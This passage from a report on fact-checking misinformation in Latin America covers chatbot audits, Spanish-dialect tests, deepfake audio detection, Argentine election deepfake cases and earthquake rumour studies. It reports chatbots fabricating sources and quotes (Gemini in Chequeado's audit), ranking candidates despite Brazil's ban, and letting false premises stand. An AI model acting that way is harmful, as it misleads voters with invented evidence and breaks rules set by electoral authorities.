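All five models did worse on claims worded as facts than on claims worded as opinions. GPT-4o's accuracy was 65% on the former and 79% on the latter. The researchers suspect that the models rely more on tone and plausibility than on knowledge of the subject. The fact and opinion labels, which GPT-3.5 assigned, are somewhat unreliable. A manual check found 48 of 50 correct, but one German claim was labelled an opinion even though it stated, falsely, that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and therefore came from a laboratory, which is clearly a factual claim.

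GPT-4o's results on 1,970 claims about events after its cut-off are better evidence that wording matters. The model gave a verdict on 917 of them and was right on 83.5% of those, a higher rate than on the main set. The researchers consider it possible that OpenAI had added newer material to the model. If not, GPT-4o had no record of the events and presumably judged the claims by how they sounded, or answered "false" because that was usually right. A model that works this way has the same weakness as the style-based classifiers.

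The developers have since replaced all five models, so the percentages are out of date. The scoring method is still useful because it reports the share of claims that each model declined to judge, and an accuracy figure means little without that share.

### Which Spanish?

Even an exact score for Spanish would average over some twenty countries. Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Es igual pero no es lo mismo*, tested whether nine models could distinguish seven varieties of Spanish. For each variety, they asked each model the same 30 multiple-choice questions, 20 on grammar and 10 on vocabulary, and told it to answer as a native of the region. One question asked whether "vístete y corre" or "vístete y córrele" ("get dressed and run") sounds more natural. The second is the expected answer for Mexico and Central America.

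GPT-4o, the best model, chose the expected answer to 29 of the 30 questions for Spain, 28 for the River Plate region of Argentina and Uruguay, 24 for Chile and 21 for Mexico and Central America. Across all nine models, the average was about 23 for Spain and 15 for Mexico and Central America. Some questions had only two options, so 15 may not be much better than guessing. Mayor-Rocher and colleagues call the low scores for Mexico and Central America surprising, because Mexican Spanish has the most speakers, and suspect that the training data is the cause. The models' average score for a variety had a correlation of 0.94 with the amount of text from the same countries in a large web collection, but this is based on only seven data points.

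The test may explain part of the weak result. It treats Mexico and all of Central America as one variety of Spanish, and the expected answer for a vehicle that carries many people is "colectivo" or "bus", although many Mexicans would say "camión". The researchers warn that 30 questions are few and that some may not represent a variety well.

None of the questions tested whether a model could judge if a claim was true, and picking the phrase a Guatemalan would use is harder than understanding it. A model could miss "córrele" and still correctly reject a rumour about Guatemalan tally sheets. However, it could misread a claim before checking it. In a Mexican post about election day, a "casilla" is a polling station, while in Spain it is usually a box on a form. A model that assumed the meaning used in Spain would look for evidence on the wrong claim.

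To measure how often this happens, researchers would have to word the same claims in several language varieties and compare the verdicts. Suitable material is becoming easier to find. *La Leaderboard*, a public ranking of language models by Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues (2025), includes a fake-news task and test sets in the Spanish of Mexico, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay.

### Where the search results come from

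Web search should help most where a model's training data has little information, if it finds pages by people close to the event. Kerche and colleagues tested which news outlets web search finds. They took 1,901 events from news published between 29 April and 29 May 2025 in Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, Chile, Peru, Venezuela, El Salvador and Haiti, and turned each into a question. They sent 49,207 requests to four language models with web search (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 3 and Perplexity Sonar) and three search engines (Google, Bing and Yahoo), varying the language and the user's location.

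When someone in the country asked in its language, only 41.3% of the news outlets that the search engines returned were domestic. The share was lower for every language model, by 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 9.2 for Claude, 9.5 for Grok and 11.6 for Perplexity. Brazil and Argentina were the only countries where domestic outlets made up more than half of the results in every system.

Kerche and colleagues also measured how far each system relied on the same few outlets:

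effective number of outlets = 1 / C

Here C is the chance that two outlets drawn at random from the results for two different questions are the same. If every answer came from one newspaper, C and the effective number would both be 1. For local users asking about a single country, the effective number was 16 for GPT-4o mini, 18 for Perplexity, 29 for Claude and 42 for Grok, compared with 24 for Google, 45 for Yahoo and 54 for Bing. Claude and Grok therefore drew on a wider range of outlets than Google did for these users, although the paper's title describes language models' news as less diverse. GPT-4o mini's figure may be too low, because the researchers could count only the sources it cited, not everything it retrieved.

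The study measured the answers' sources, not their accuracy. The models it tested are also old: Kerche and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to help write their code, but the Claude model they tested was 3.5 Haiku. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map Spain Released* describes a larger study of about 400,000 answers in Spanish and English from the free versions of ten systems, but it concerns news about Spain.

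Foreign sources do little harm when a voter asks who won a presidential election, because the international press will have the result. But suppose a message in Cusco claims, two days before the vote, that the electoral jury has struck a candidate for mayor off the ballot. The evidence would be the jury's resolution and perhaps a report on a local radio station's website. An assistant that reads three foreign outlets and one from Lima finds nothing. It answers that there is no evidence for the claim, which is true of the sources it read, and the voter concludes that the rumour is false. If the only page it finds is the rumour, the assistant may repeat it.

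In a flood, people need to know whether the bridge into town is open now. A foreign report may give the previous night's national death toll, while the news about the bridge is in a post by the municipality. An assistant relying on distant coverage can also easily describe a flood in the wrong town, because many Latin American countries have a Santa Rosa or a San José.

The figures probably understate the problem for such places, because the researchers left out events with fewer than five mentions in their news database and counted a Lima newspaper as domestic for a story from Cusco. A higher domestic share is not always better, though. Where the government tightly controls the press, as in Venezuela, a foreign outlet may be more reliable on a disputed vote count.

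### Election audits of models that have since been replaced

Before the US election of November 2024, the news site Proof News, a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study and Factchequeado asked five models the same election questions in English and Spanish. More than half of the Spanish answers contained incorrect information, compared with 43% of the English ones. Llama 3, which had powered the assistant inside WhatsApp, got nearly two-thirds wrong in Spanish and about half in English, according to The Star's *Voting rights groups worry AI models are generating inaccurate and misleading responses* (2024). Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* reported that the gap was also wide for Mixtral and Claude but fairly small for GPT-4 and Gemini.

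Factchequeado's version of the article adds that the models answered questions in Spanish with information about elections in Latin America and Spain instead of the United States. They had apparently inferred the country from the language. A voter in Honduras could have a related problem if an assistant infers the country the same way and gives information about Mexico or Spain.

The best-documented test in a Spanish-speaking Latican American country took place in Ecuador on 13 April 2025, the day of the presidential run-off between Daniel Noboa and Luisa González. That morning, Carolina Curvale asked ChatGPT 4o, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 and Meta's Llama who would win and whom she should vote for (*Inteligencia artificial y elecciones: un experimento en el balotaje ecuatoriano 2025*, 2026).

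DeepSeek answered about the 2023 election. It named Jan Topic and Yaku Pérez, neither of whom was in the run-off, and suggested uniting behind Noboa or Topic to avoid a government aligned with former president Rafael Correa. Gemini and Llama referred her to the electoral authorities, and Claude replied that its reliable knowledge ended in October 2024. Only ChatGPT used current information, and it declined to predict a winner or recommend a vote. The four outlets it cited were El HuffPost, Reuters, The Guardian and El País, none of them Ecuadorian.

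The test used only one answer per question from each model, so it can't give an error rate. It also didn't cover the information voters most need to get right, such as where to vote and which document to bring. Nobody appears to have published a comparable audit for Chile's 2025 election or Colombia's 2026 election.

In an Argentine exercise closer to ordinary use, students working with Chequeado asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini about the news in mid-2025, sometimes including a deliberate mistake in the question (Krauss and Schejtman, 2026). The answers were generally correct, but a chatbot asked about an imminent election could describe one from two years earlier. When students asked why Argentina would *not* use the D'Hondt method, its usual formula for allocating seats, in that October's legislative elections, the chatbots did not always correct the premise. They cited mostly reputable sources,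 but the sources did not always support the answers. Results varied considerably between students, and Krauss and Schejtman give no rates and call their data insufficient.

### Newer systems and a presidential speech

*¿Qué tan confiables son los chatbots para verificar afirmaciones políticas?* (Chequeado, 2026) audits newer systems more systematically. Chequeado's staff took 14 claims on subjects such as poverty, jobs and crime from President Javier Milei's speech to Congress on 1 March 2026. During the speech, one to two hours after it and the next day, they asked chatbots whether the claims were true. Of the 106 answers they could analyse, 36% had some kind of problem.

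| System | Share of answers with a problem | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (3 Flash) | 53% | 18 of 34 |
| ChatGPT (including GPT-5.3) | 34% | 14 of 41 |
| Grok, inside X | 25% | 6 of 24 |
| AI answers in Google search | 14% | 1 of 7 |

The numbers of answers, except Gemini's total, are calculated from the published percentages. The ranking is weak evidence, since Google's apparently good result depends on seven answers. A "problem" could also be loaded language or a badly chosen statistic, so 36% is not the share of wrong verdicts.

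Many of the faulty answers used correct figures. One answer about whether Milei had cut the state workforce by 20% compared a total that included military and security staff with another that excluded them. An AI answer in Google search compared monthly poverty figures, although specialists recommend half-yearly ones. Readers will find such errors hard to spot because each number is correct when checked separately. The errors also have little to do with how well a model handles dialect, since GPT-4o's dialect performance was strong for Argentina.

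Only Gemini invented material. It attributed to Milei a remark crediting a labour reform that the government enacted five days after the speech. It also linked to Chequeado articles and official pages that did not exist. Chequeado tried a longer instruction telling the model to follow journalistic standards and look for primary sources and earlier fact-checks. With this instruction, Gemini made up sources in seven of eight answers, while ChatGPT found the relevant Chequeado article every time.

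Chequeado does not say whether Gemini had web search on in that part of the test. If it was off, Gemini could only have composed the links the instruction required from memory. Without the longer instruction, 42% of Gemini's answers and 35% of ChatGPT's had a problem, a gap too small to mean much in samples of this size. Both models were recent in March 2026, but their developers have since released newer ones.

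Newer models do not necessarily produce fewer falsehoods. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites a monitor by the company NewsGuard that found leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year before. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study that found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers to election questions in May 2026. This figure is not directly comparable to Chequeado's 36%, because Forum AI counted only factual errors and Chequeado counted problems of any kind.

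### Asking Grok about a post

X users can ask Grok about a claim without leaving the platform, often within minutes of its appearance. When Chequeado tested Grok there, it found that Grok had misjudged one of Milei's claims before Chequeado published its check. Nine minutes after publication, another user asked the same question, and Grok used the new article and answered correctly. Grok drew on Chequeado's work whenever a relevant check existed, but there were only three such checks at that point.

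The British fact-checker Full Fact found a similar pattern in English. Since February 2026 its staff have asked the main chatbots about claims just before publishing their own articles. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, including cases where chatbots judged AI-generated pictures to be real. This count alone does not give an error rate. Some chatbots gave the right answer days later, often citing Full Fact, but others kept repeating the mistake.

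In these cases the assistant was relaying a fact-checker's work, and it was least reliable in the hours before that work existed. A better model might avoid the muddled poverty statistics, but it would still have had little to go on when the fake Macri video spread on the eve of the Buenos Aires vote, unless it could judge the video itself. Newsrooms can help by publishing a short, searchable correction before the full article is ready, because assistants may pick it up within minutes.

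### Brazil's rule against recommending candidates

Brazil has gone further than its neighbours in testing chatbots during a campaign, partly because it has a rule to test them against. For the 2026 election, its electoral court banned AI tools from ranking or recommending candidates, even when a user asks. Weeks later, the news agency AFP asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini for the best candidates, and all three gave rankings, as The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reported. In August, the campaign group Ekō found that the same three chatbots and Meta AI recommended candidates and gave false or misleading information, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026).

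*Boca de IA* (2026), a series by the Rio de Janeiro technology institute ITS Rio, has the more useful design. Its researchers asked several chatbots "em quem devo votar?" ("whom should I vote for?") in March, before the rule took effect, and again in May, about two months after it did. An electoral authority in a Spanish-speaking country could do the same with questions about polling places, documents and valid ballots, for which it already has the correct answers. Repeating the questions each month, in the wording local voters use, would show whether a chatbot update had made the answers worse shortly before a vote.

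## Detecting synthetic audio, images and video

A matching program finds old fact-checks, and a chatbot mostly repeats what others have published, so neither helps much with a new fake recording. Someone has to examine the sound or picture itself. Detectors can help with synthetic media (audio, images or video that AI has generated or altered), but copying and compression damage the traces they rely on. In Argentina's recent election cases, judges and fact-checkers made more progress with ordinary evidence, such as court files or the original of a doctored video.

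### How common the fakes are

Chequeado's *El uso de la inteligencia artificial en las desinformaciones del 2024* (2025) gathered 217 AI-generated falsehoods that 11 fact-checking organisations in nine Latin American countries found in 2024. Scams made up 26.7% of them, and many of these scams put a synthetic voice over real footage of a newsreader. Elections accounted for 23%, but most of those falsehoods concerned the US presidential election, with Venezuela's the second most common subject. The rest included false celebrity endorsements and images of wars and disasters.

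That works out at fewer than two cases a month per organisation, a figure that reflects what the organisations checked more than how common synthetic media was. Like other counts of published fact-checks, the total covers only what they chose to examine, and it misses any fake that fooled them. In Colombia they found at least a dozen fake investment reports posing as Noticias Caracol broadcasts, and the total would have been lower if a newsroom had checked only one of them. To measure prevalence, researchers would have to draw a random sample of posts and find out how many were synthetic.

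The Brazilian fact-checker Lupa has collected 1,294 fact-checks of AI-related content in at least ten languages, Ferreira (2026) reports in *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns*. The yearly number rose from 160 in 2023 to 578 in 2025. Part of the rise may come from fact-checkers paying more attention to AI or adding more of their work to Google's Fact Check Explorer, the search tool Lupa used. Only 198 were in Spanish, compared with 427 in English.

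### Four ways to examine a file

The most direct method is to look for traces left by the generator. These can be visible, such as lips that don't match the words, or statistical, such as unnaturally regular sound or missing frequencies. Most detectors are classifiers trained on real and synthetic files. Some audio detectors reduce each fraction of a second to a few dozen numbers describing its frequencies. Others analyse the raw sound wave or a spectrogram, which is a picture of how the frequencies change over time. In March 2024, Prisa Media launched VerificAudio, an audio detector for journalists working in Spanish (Nieman Lab, 2024).

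Speaker comparison is a test of whether a voice belongs to a particular person. It can expose an impersonator, but a good voice clone reproduces many of the features the test measures.

Provenance data are a signed record that a camera or an AI generator can attach to a file, showing how the file was made and later edited. Software can check whether anyone has tampered with that record. A watermark is a faint signal that the generator hides in the sound or pixels and that a matching detector can find. Both methods require the toolmaker to cooperate. Anyone running an open-source generator can usually switch the watermark off, so a missing watermark doesn't show that a file is authentic.

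| Method | After compression by WhatsApp | After re-recording from a loudspeaker or screen |
|---|---|---|
| Generator traces | Fine detail disappears, and new distortions can look like traces of AI | Echo, noise or screen patterns cover many of the traces |
| Speaker comparison | Pitch and accent mostly survive, but finer features suffer | Scores are unreliable unless the laboratory has calibrated the software for such files |
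| Provenance data | The app normally strips them from photos and videos | The new file has none, or describes only the second device |
| Watermark | It often survives, because developers design it to | It weakens and may disappear |

Forwarding a message inside WhatsApp usually passes on the same compressed file, so the quality doesn't drop. It drops when someone downloads the file, trims it, adds a caption and uploads it elsewhere, which compresses it again. Written labels can also get lost when a video is reshared. In 2025 a TikTok account posted a joke video of Axel Kicillof, governor of Buenos Aires province, and stated that it was AI-made. Other users then shared it as a real confession of his failures, according to Chequeado's *Quinto panorama anti desinformación de cara a las elecciones legislativas* (2025).

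### Forensia and a WhatsApp voice

Argentine fact-checkers could have suspect voice recordings analyzed with software before voice cloning was common. In September 2019, during the election campaign, an audio clip spread on WhatsApp in which congressman Guillermo Montenegro supposedly made racist remarks about people who voted for Kirchnerism, the rival political movement. Chequeado paid 10,000 pesos for a report from the laboratory that had developed the program Forensia at CONICET, Argentina's national research council. According to Poynter (2019), this was the program's first use for fact-checking.

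Forensia measures about 90 features of a voice, most of them unrelated to the words. It compares the disputed clip with genuine recordings of the suspected speaker, and then with a large database of voices from the same region. The second comparison matters because two people from Mar del Plata may sound alike simply because they share an accent. Forensic laboratories commonly express the result as a likelihood ratio:

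LR = P(voice features | the suspect is speaking) / P(voice features | someone else is speaking)

The Montenegro clip scored −1 on a scale from −5 to +5. Jorge Gurlekian, who ran the laboratory, concluded that the voice was very unlikely to be Montenegro's. If the scale is the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, as is usual in this field, −1 means that the clip's features were ten times as likely if someone else was speaking. A fact-checker who started out undecided would then put the chance that it was Montenegro at about 9%. One who had good reason to be 90% sure it was him would still put it at 47%. The score is useful evidence but well short of proof, and Gurlekian advised fact-checkers to combine it with other evidence, as a judge does with a DNA test.

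The program needs at least 15 seconds of varied speech, so a clip of someone repeating "sí" is not enough. It works best with uncompressed sound but accepts WhatsApp files. For court cases, CONICET's *Protocolo para la Pericias Forenses de Voz* has the laboratory first pre-process the disputed recording so that the court can decide whether it is fit for comparison.

### Tests on Latin American accents

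Developers have trained most voice detectors on English or Chinese. HABLA is a Spanish-language dataset with accents from Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Peru and Venezuela. It has more than 22,000 genuine clips and 58,000 fakes made with six synthesis methods, according to *Comprehensive Layer-wise Analysis of SSL Models for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025). Researchers can use it to test whether a detector mistakes an unfamiliar accent for a synthetic voice.

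Risques, Bhagtani and colleagues (2025) at Purdue University in the United States built a newer dataset, *HISPASpoof*. They took 6,241 genuine clips in Argentine, Chilean, Colombian, Mexican, Peruvian and European Spanish, and used six voice-cloning programs to produce the same sentences. They trained five detectors on different datasets and tested them on speakers and cloning programs absent from the training data.

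The results are equal error rates. A detector scores each clip, and the researchers set the cut-off so that the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine clips it wrongly flags. That share is the equal error rate, and guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | Trained and tested in English | Trained in English, tested on HISPASpoof | Trained on an older Spanish set, tested on HISPASpoof | Trained and tested on HISPASpoof |
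|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFCC-GMM | 3.6% | 42.7% | 45.5% | 1.6% |
| MFCC-ResNet | 13.1% | 41.7% | 46.3% | 5.2% |
| Spec-ResNet | 11.0% | 43.2% | 48.9% | 0.7% |
| PaSST | 4.8% | 32.1% | 11.8% | 4.1% |
| Wav2Vec2-AASIST | 0.3% | 19.9% | 22.0% | 10.3% |

A newsroom should not rely on a detector tested only in English. Risques and colleagues conclude that detection depends on language, but their results suggest other causes too. The English training data date from 2019, so the training and test speech differed in cloning programs as well as language. When the researchers trained the detectors on an older set of Spanish speech instead, four of the five did slightly worse on HISPASpoof than after English training. That Spanish set was small and used only two synthesis programs. Training on recent and varied fakes may matter at least as much as training on Spanish ones.

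The detectors with low error rates in the last column are not reliably accurate on other Spanish recordings either. On the older Spanish set, the HISPASpoof-trained Wav2Vec2-AASIST had an error rate of 43.6%, and only LFCC-GMM had a rate below 17%. One of the two cloning programs meant to be unfamiliar in the main test was an earlier version of a program in the training data, which probably made the test easier. Risques and colleagues did not report results for compressed or re-recorded clips, the kind a tip line receives.

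Even the detector with the best result would raise many false alarms where fakes are rare. Suppose 1% of the voice notes reaching a tip line were synthetic. At an equal error rate of 0.7%, about 58% of the notes flagged would actually be synthetic. At 19.9%, the best score after training on English, only about 4% would be.

### The night before the Buenos Aires vote

The fake Macri video of May 2025 is a good test of how much detection can do in a few hours, because the court's order records the times. The city of Buenos Aires was to elect legislators on Sunday 18 May. The night before, during the legal ban on campaigning, accounts supporting President Milei posted a video on X in which Macri appeared to withdraw his party's leading candidate, Silvia Lospennato, and ask people to vote for Manuel Adorni, Milei's spokesman. *Milei, Macri exchange insults as fake AI video angers PRO* (Buenos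 Aires Times, 2025) noted that the clip was low quality and Macri's voice was stiff. Several fact-checking organisations flagged it as false, but only after many people had shared it.

Lospennato's alliance complained to the city's electoral court at 22:57. Court staff certified that the video was on nine X accounts, and by 02:49 three judges had signed an order. Tribunal Electoral's *Jarvis, Ezequiel Edgardo sobre causas electorales* (2025) explains that the judges treated the video as false because the court had no resignation from Lospennato on file and Macri had denied the video's content on his verified account. The order mentions no detector, and the judges didn't need one to establish that Lospennato was still a candidate.

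The court gave X two hours from notification to delete the posts. It left the complainants to draft the notice and deliver it to the company, which was odd given that the polls would open in a few hours. It also asked the city's electoral management body to publicise the decision and sent the file to prosecutors. Milei's party denied involvement, and on election day Milei called Macri a crybaby. Macri called the video "an attempt at electoral fraud", according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Mauricio Macri denounces deepfake AI videos spread by pro-Milei trolls*.

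The case led to proposals for new rules. In August the constitutional lawyer Andrés Gil Domínguez sued the national government, seeking compulsory labels on AI-made content and rapid removal of election deepfakes. The government replied that it lacked the power to order such measures and that too little time remained before October's national legislative elections. The prosecutor, Gonzalez (2025), argued on 29 September that the courts should hear the claim, and noted that the national electoral chamber had set up a unit to look for suitable detection tools. A bill in the Cámara de Diputados (2025) would ban using AI to impersonate people and deceive voters. Another, by the deputy Agost Carreño (2025), would bar from office those who take part in AI election disinformation.

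### October's copies, and a real crowd

The same trick was used again before the October elections. In one video, Jorge Taiana, a candidate for Congress in Buenos Aires province, appeared to announce his withdrawal. Chequeado noticed that his teeth changed from frame to frame. Such clues are useful but don't last, since newer video generators may not make the same mistakes. Chequeado warns that both detection tools and visual inspection are far from infallible.

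Another fake showed Macri endorsing Provincias Unidas, a rival of the alliance his party had joined. La Nación's *Elecciones legislativas* explained that its makers had put new sound on one of his 2015 campaign advertisements. Once a fact-checker has found the original, anyone can compare the two. A reverse image search, which looks for similar pictures online, can often find the source even when compression has ruined the finer traces, because it compares the scene as a whole. Such a search would not have helped with Taiana's video, which had no single original.

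Real images can also be mistaken for fakes. After Milei's party held a rally in Entre Ríos province in September 2025, social media users accused it of using AI to enlarge the crowd and said that it couldn't have filled a room for 40 people. Chequeado found that the images were real and that other photos and videos also showed a large crowd. Comparing footage was again the stronger method, because a low score from an AI detector only means that the software found no traces it recognised. Footage of the same crowd filmed by several people from different places is hard to explain if the crowd was small.

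### A score of 76% and no conclusion

In Honduras, a YouTube channel called Honduras Gate published recordings attributed to former president Juan Orlando Hernández. In one, the speaker supposedly announced a candidacy, and in another he asked for money to set up a digital operation against Mexico, Colombia and the Zelaya family. In May 2026, a private client sent a Spanish laboratory links to both recordings.

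Graudio Forensics' *Informe pericial de Autenticidad e Integridad de audio* (2026) found 64 cuts in the first recording and none in the second. It put the probability of AI-made speech at 76% and 72%, and called both figures high, but concluded that an unequivocal finding would require the original files and the recording device.

That caution matters more than the percentages. The laboratory had worked from MP3 copies made with an online converter, and their metadata did not include a creation date, device or recording app. It treated traces of AAC, another audio format, as evidence that someone had re-encoded the first recording. But YouTube commonly delivers sound in AAC, so the download alone could explain the traces. A score of 76% means little unless the laboratory knows how often its software gives such a score to genuine recordings downloaded from YouTube.

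### The Spagnuolo recordings

A major dispute over a possibly synthetic voice began in Argentina in August 2025, two months before the national elections. In the recordings, a voice attributed to Diego Spagnuolo, then head of the national disability agency, ANDIS, described alleged bribes in medicine purchases and mentioned senior officials. The journalist Mauro Federico gave prosecutors the files on a pen drive. The Buenos Aires Times reported that they were allegedly made between August and October 2024.

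Spagnuolo's first lawyers argued that the recordings were inadmissible because someone had made them without his consent. The defence alleged that digital tools had imitated his voice only when Mauricio D'Alessandro took over, according to La Nación's *Qué dijo Diego Spagnuolo*. The change of argument may count against the claim of imitation, but it doesn't settle whether the recordings are genuine. La Voz de San Justo reported that a majority of the appeals chamber found that nobody had yet established whether the files were edited or AI-made.

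The Gendarmería, a national security force, handled the forensic work. The defence tried to stop it, objecting that the 58 files under examination had not been part of the case, but the judge refused (La Voz de San Justo's *Causa ANDIS*). On 29 October 2026, news came out that the experts could not determine whether the recordings were authentic. Perfil's *Causa ANDIS* (2026) reported this in its headline, but the headline of La Prensa's *Causa ANDIS* (2026) said the experts had found the recordings "not authentic".

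D'Alessandro went further the next day, saying the analysis had confirmed AI manipulation. He said the best-known line, about an alleged 3% share for the president's sister, was an artificial creation assembled from words in longer recordings. Splicing genuine words together would not require AI. La Brújula 24's *D'Alessandro sobre los audios de Spagnuolo* (2026) reported his remarks and added that failing to confirm a recording's authenticity does not prove it false, and that the case file did not yet contain a signed final report.

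The final report followed on 12 November. M24Digital's *Gendarmería no pudo confirmar que los audios sean de Spagnuolo* (2026) reports that the experts initially ruled out 43 of the 58 files because of their length and found 14 suitable for further analysis. They heard abrupt breaks, sudden changes in background noise, and signs that someone had played the recordings through a loudspeaker and recorded them again. Their speaker-comparison software was not calibrated for such copies, so they could not compare the voice with a known sample of Spagnuolo's. They noted breathing, pauses and changes of intonation typical of human speech, but could not conclusively rule out AI. El Diario Paraná's *El peritaje de Gendarmería en ANDIS no pudo confirmar la voz* (2026) likewise reported possible edits but no proof of fakery. Five experts for the prosecution disputed the procedure.

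Re-recording therefore prevented the software from giving either side the answer it wanted. Someone could exploit this by circulating a re-recorded copy, either to discredit a genuine recording or to hide the traces of a voice clone. But the investigation does not depend on the voice alone. Judge Farah, who dissented in the appeals chamber, argued that the recordings contained details about the alleged scheme that investigators could verify. In late October 2026 Spagnuolo was still under indictment, and judicial sources told La Brújula 24 that the decisions against him rested on documents and other evidence.

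## Rumours in earthquakes, epidemics and other emergencies

The forensic experts in the Spagnuolo case reported more than a year after the recordings surfaced. But after an earthquake, people on the coast may have minutes to decide whether a tsunami warning is real, and a fact-checker has almost nothing to compare it with. Researchers have therefore looked for clues in how people react to a rumour, such as how many contradict it. Most of their evidence comes from social media data they analysed afterwards, when they already knew which claims were true.

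### Truths and rumours after the 2010 earthquake in Chile

On 27 February 2010, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off the coast of central Chile, and a tsunami reached the shore minutes later. Nearly 560 people died. In *Twitter Under Crisis*, Mendoza, Poblete and Castillo (2010) studied how confirmed news and false rumours spread on Twitter in the following days. They collected 4.7 million tweets and picked seven reports that proved true and seven that proved false. For each report, they classified between 42 and 700 differently worded tweets as affirming, denying or questioning it.

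The team published the full counts in a later paper. The row without Valparaíso is calculated from those counts, and the percentages exclude unrelated tweets.

| Claim | Affirm | Deny | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven true reports | 1,123 (97%) | 4 (0.3%) | 30 (3%) |
| Seven false rumours | 502 (32%) | 836 (54%) | 216 (14%) |
| False: tsunami warning in Valparaíso | 45 | 605 | 27 |
| False: looting in parts of Santiago | 218 | 2 | 20 |
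| True: looting of a supermarket in Concepción | 149 | 0 | 2 |
| True: tsunami in Iloca and Duao | 140 | 0 | 4 |
| Six false rumours without Valparaíso | 457 (52%) | 231 (26%) | 189 (22%) |

The 54% figure depends heavily on the Valparaíso rumour, which accounts for 605 of the 836 denials. Without it, most tweets about false rumours affirmed them. But denials still made up at least 27% of the tweets about each of the seven rumours except the one about looting in Santiago, compared with no more than 3% for any true report. Hardly anyone denied the Santiago rumour, perhaps because looters really had raided a supermarket in Concepción. A program that looked for denials would have classified it as true.

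The counts also leave out identical retweets, so they measure how many differently worded denials people posted, not how many people saw one. Because the counts cover four days, they don't show whether the denials came in the first hour, when a warning system would need them.

The tsunami in Iloca and Duao is the most worrying case for anyone designing a detection system. People reported it on Twitter while the authorities were ignoring it, and it was one of the most destructive parts of the disaster. A program that treated official statements as the truth would have found no support for reports that could save lives.

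### From counting denials to scoring credibility

The same three researchers then tried to automate the judgement. Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete (2011), in *Information Credibility on Twitter*, used a program that detected sudden rises in groups of keywords over two months. Each burst, with the matching tweets from the two days around it, counted as one topic. They described the topics with four groups of features:

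- the messages, such as their length, question marks, and positive or negative words
- the authors, such as the age of their accounts, their followers and how much they had tweeted before
- the topic as a whole, such as the share of its tweets that contained a link
- the propagation, such as the size and depth of the tree that retweets form

Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled each topic after reading ten tweets about it, choosing between "almost certainly true", "likely to be false", "almost certainly false" and "I can't decide". Seven workers judged each topic, and five had to agree. The researchers had first offered "likely to be true", but dropped it because workers chose it almost every time. The labels therefore reflect what the workers found believable, so a convincing hoax could be labelled credible.

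The best model, a decision tree, agreed with the labels on 86% of topics, in a set split almost evenly between credible and doubtful ones. It first checked what share of a topic's tweets had links, since topics without links tended to look doubtful. Credible topics typically came from people who had tweeted a lot before, and drew many retweets.

Two years later, Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete (2013) reported a much weaker result in *Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media*. They tested several models on 288 topics and got about 62% right, compared with 53% for always choosing the larger class. A stricter cut-off kept 40% of the predictions and raised precision to about 70%. The paper doesn't explain the drop from 86%, but duplicated data may be one cause. For a companion classifier in 2011, the researchers had enlarged their data by drawing the same topics repeatedly.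 If they also did this for the 86% classifier before separating training from test topics, copies of one topic could have ended up in both sets and inflated its accuracy.

They also tested the model, which was trained on English topics, on the Spanish tweets about the Chilean earthquake, using only features that don't depend on language. Here the labels recorded whether the news was true. A clustering program grouped the tweets, and human evaluators identified 27 clusters that spread true news and three that spread false rumours. The model correctly classified 26 of the 27 true clusters and one of the three false ones.

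That makes 27 correct answers out of 30, the same score a program would get by labelling every cluster credible. Castillo and colleagues still considered the transfer a success, partly because the model usually gave true clusters higher scores than false ones. But there were only three false clusters, so a different score for one of them could change that result considerably. The test also shows how rare false rumours were among the news people shared.

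### What platform changes have done to these methods

Some of the 2011 features have since changed their meaning. One was whether an author had a "verified" account, which at the time meant that Twitter had confirmed the author's identity. X, as Twitter is now called, has sold the badge to subscribers since November 2022. It also ranks subscribers' replies higher, which affects the shape of the conversations that a program measures. Anyone with a language model can also produce 600 differently worded denials of a true tsunami warning in a few minutes.

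Researchers have also lost access to much of the data. In *A study on information disorders on social networks*, Mendoza, Valenzuela and colleagues (2023) traced stories that three Chilean fact-checking projects had rated between 2019 and 2021. In early 2022 they could retrieve 307 of 341 stories from Twitter through its free academic service. Through CrowdTangle, a monitoring tool owned by Meta, they retrieved 38 of 73 from Facebook and 75 of 131 from Instagram. Twitter, now X, ended free academic access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. The platforms could still compute credibility scores during a flood, but a university or newsroom would first have to obtain the posts.

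### Verificado19S and the 2017 earthquake in Mexico

Mexican volunteers relied more on people than on credibility scores to check information after the earthquake of 19 September 2017, which killed about 370 people and brought down more than 40 buildings in Mexico City. Within hours, media outlets, companies, NGOs and universities had formed Verificado19S to check reports of damage and requests for help. In *Fighting Disaster Misinformation in Latin America*, Flores-Saviaga and Savage (2020) used 2.9 million tweets, posts on three other platforms and a survey of 356 people to reconstruct how people used social media after the earthquake.

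Software mainly helped to organise the work. People filled in an online form to say how they could help, then received small tasks over Twitter, such as confirming that a shelter needed water. The project shared a flyer telling contributors to treat a report as verified only if they had seen the thing themselves or at least two different people had. Contributors also had to give the exact location, the contact details of any source and what was needed, according to the Ford Foundation's *Verificado19s help from technology in the aftermath of Mexico's earthquake*. Volunteers on the chat service Slack built a Twitter bot to classify and distribute information about possible fake news. However, the technologists in the survey acknowledged that few victims may have used their tools.

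The project's most useful invention may have been a picture template that included the date, time, place, needs and a contact person. A request for water becomes misleading once the water has arrived, but copies of it keep circulating. Because the picture included the time, someone who saw it on Facebook two days later could tell that it was old. Flores-Saviaga and Savage also found a Facebook user adding a date and time to a reshared post. They think these practices helped the relief effort, but they did not measure how many reports the volunteers got wrong or how many unnecessary trips the template prevented.

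### Frida Sofía

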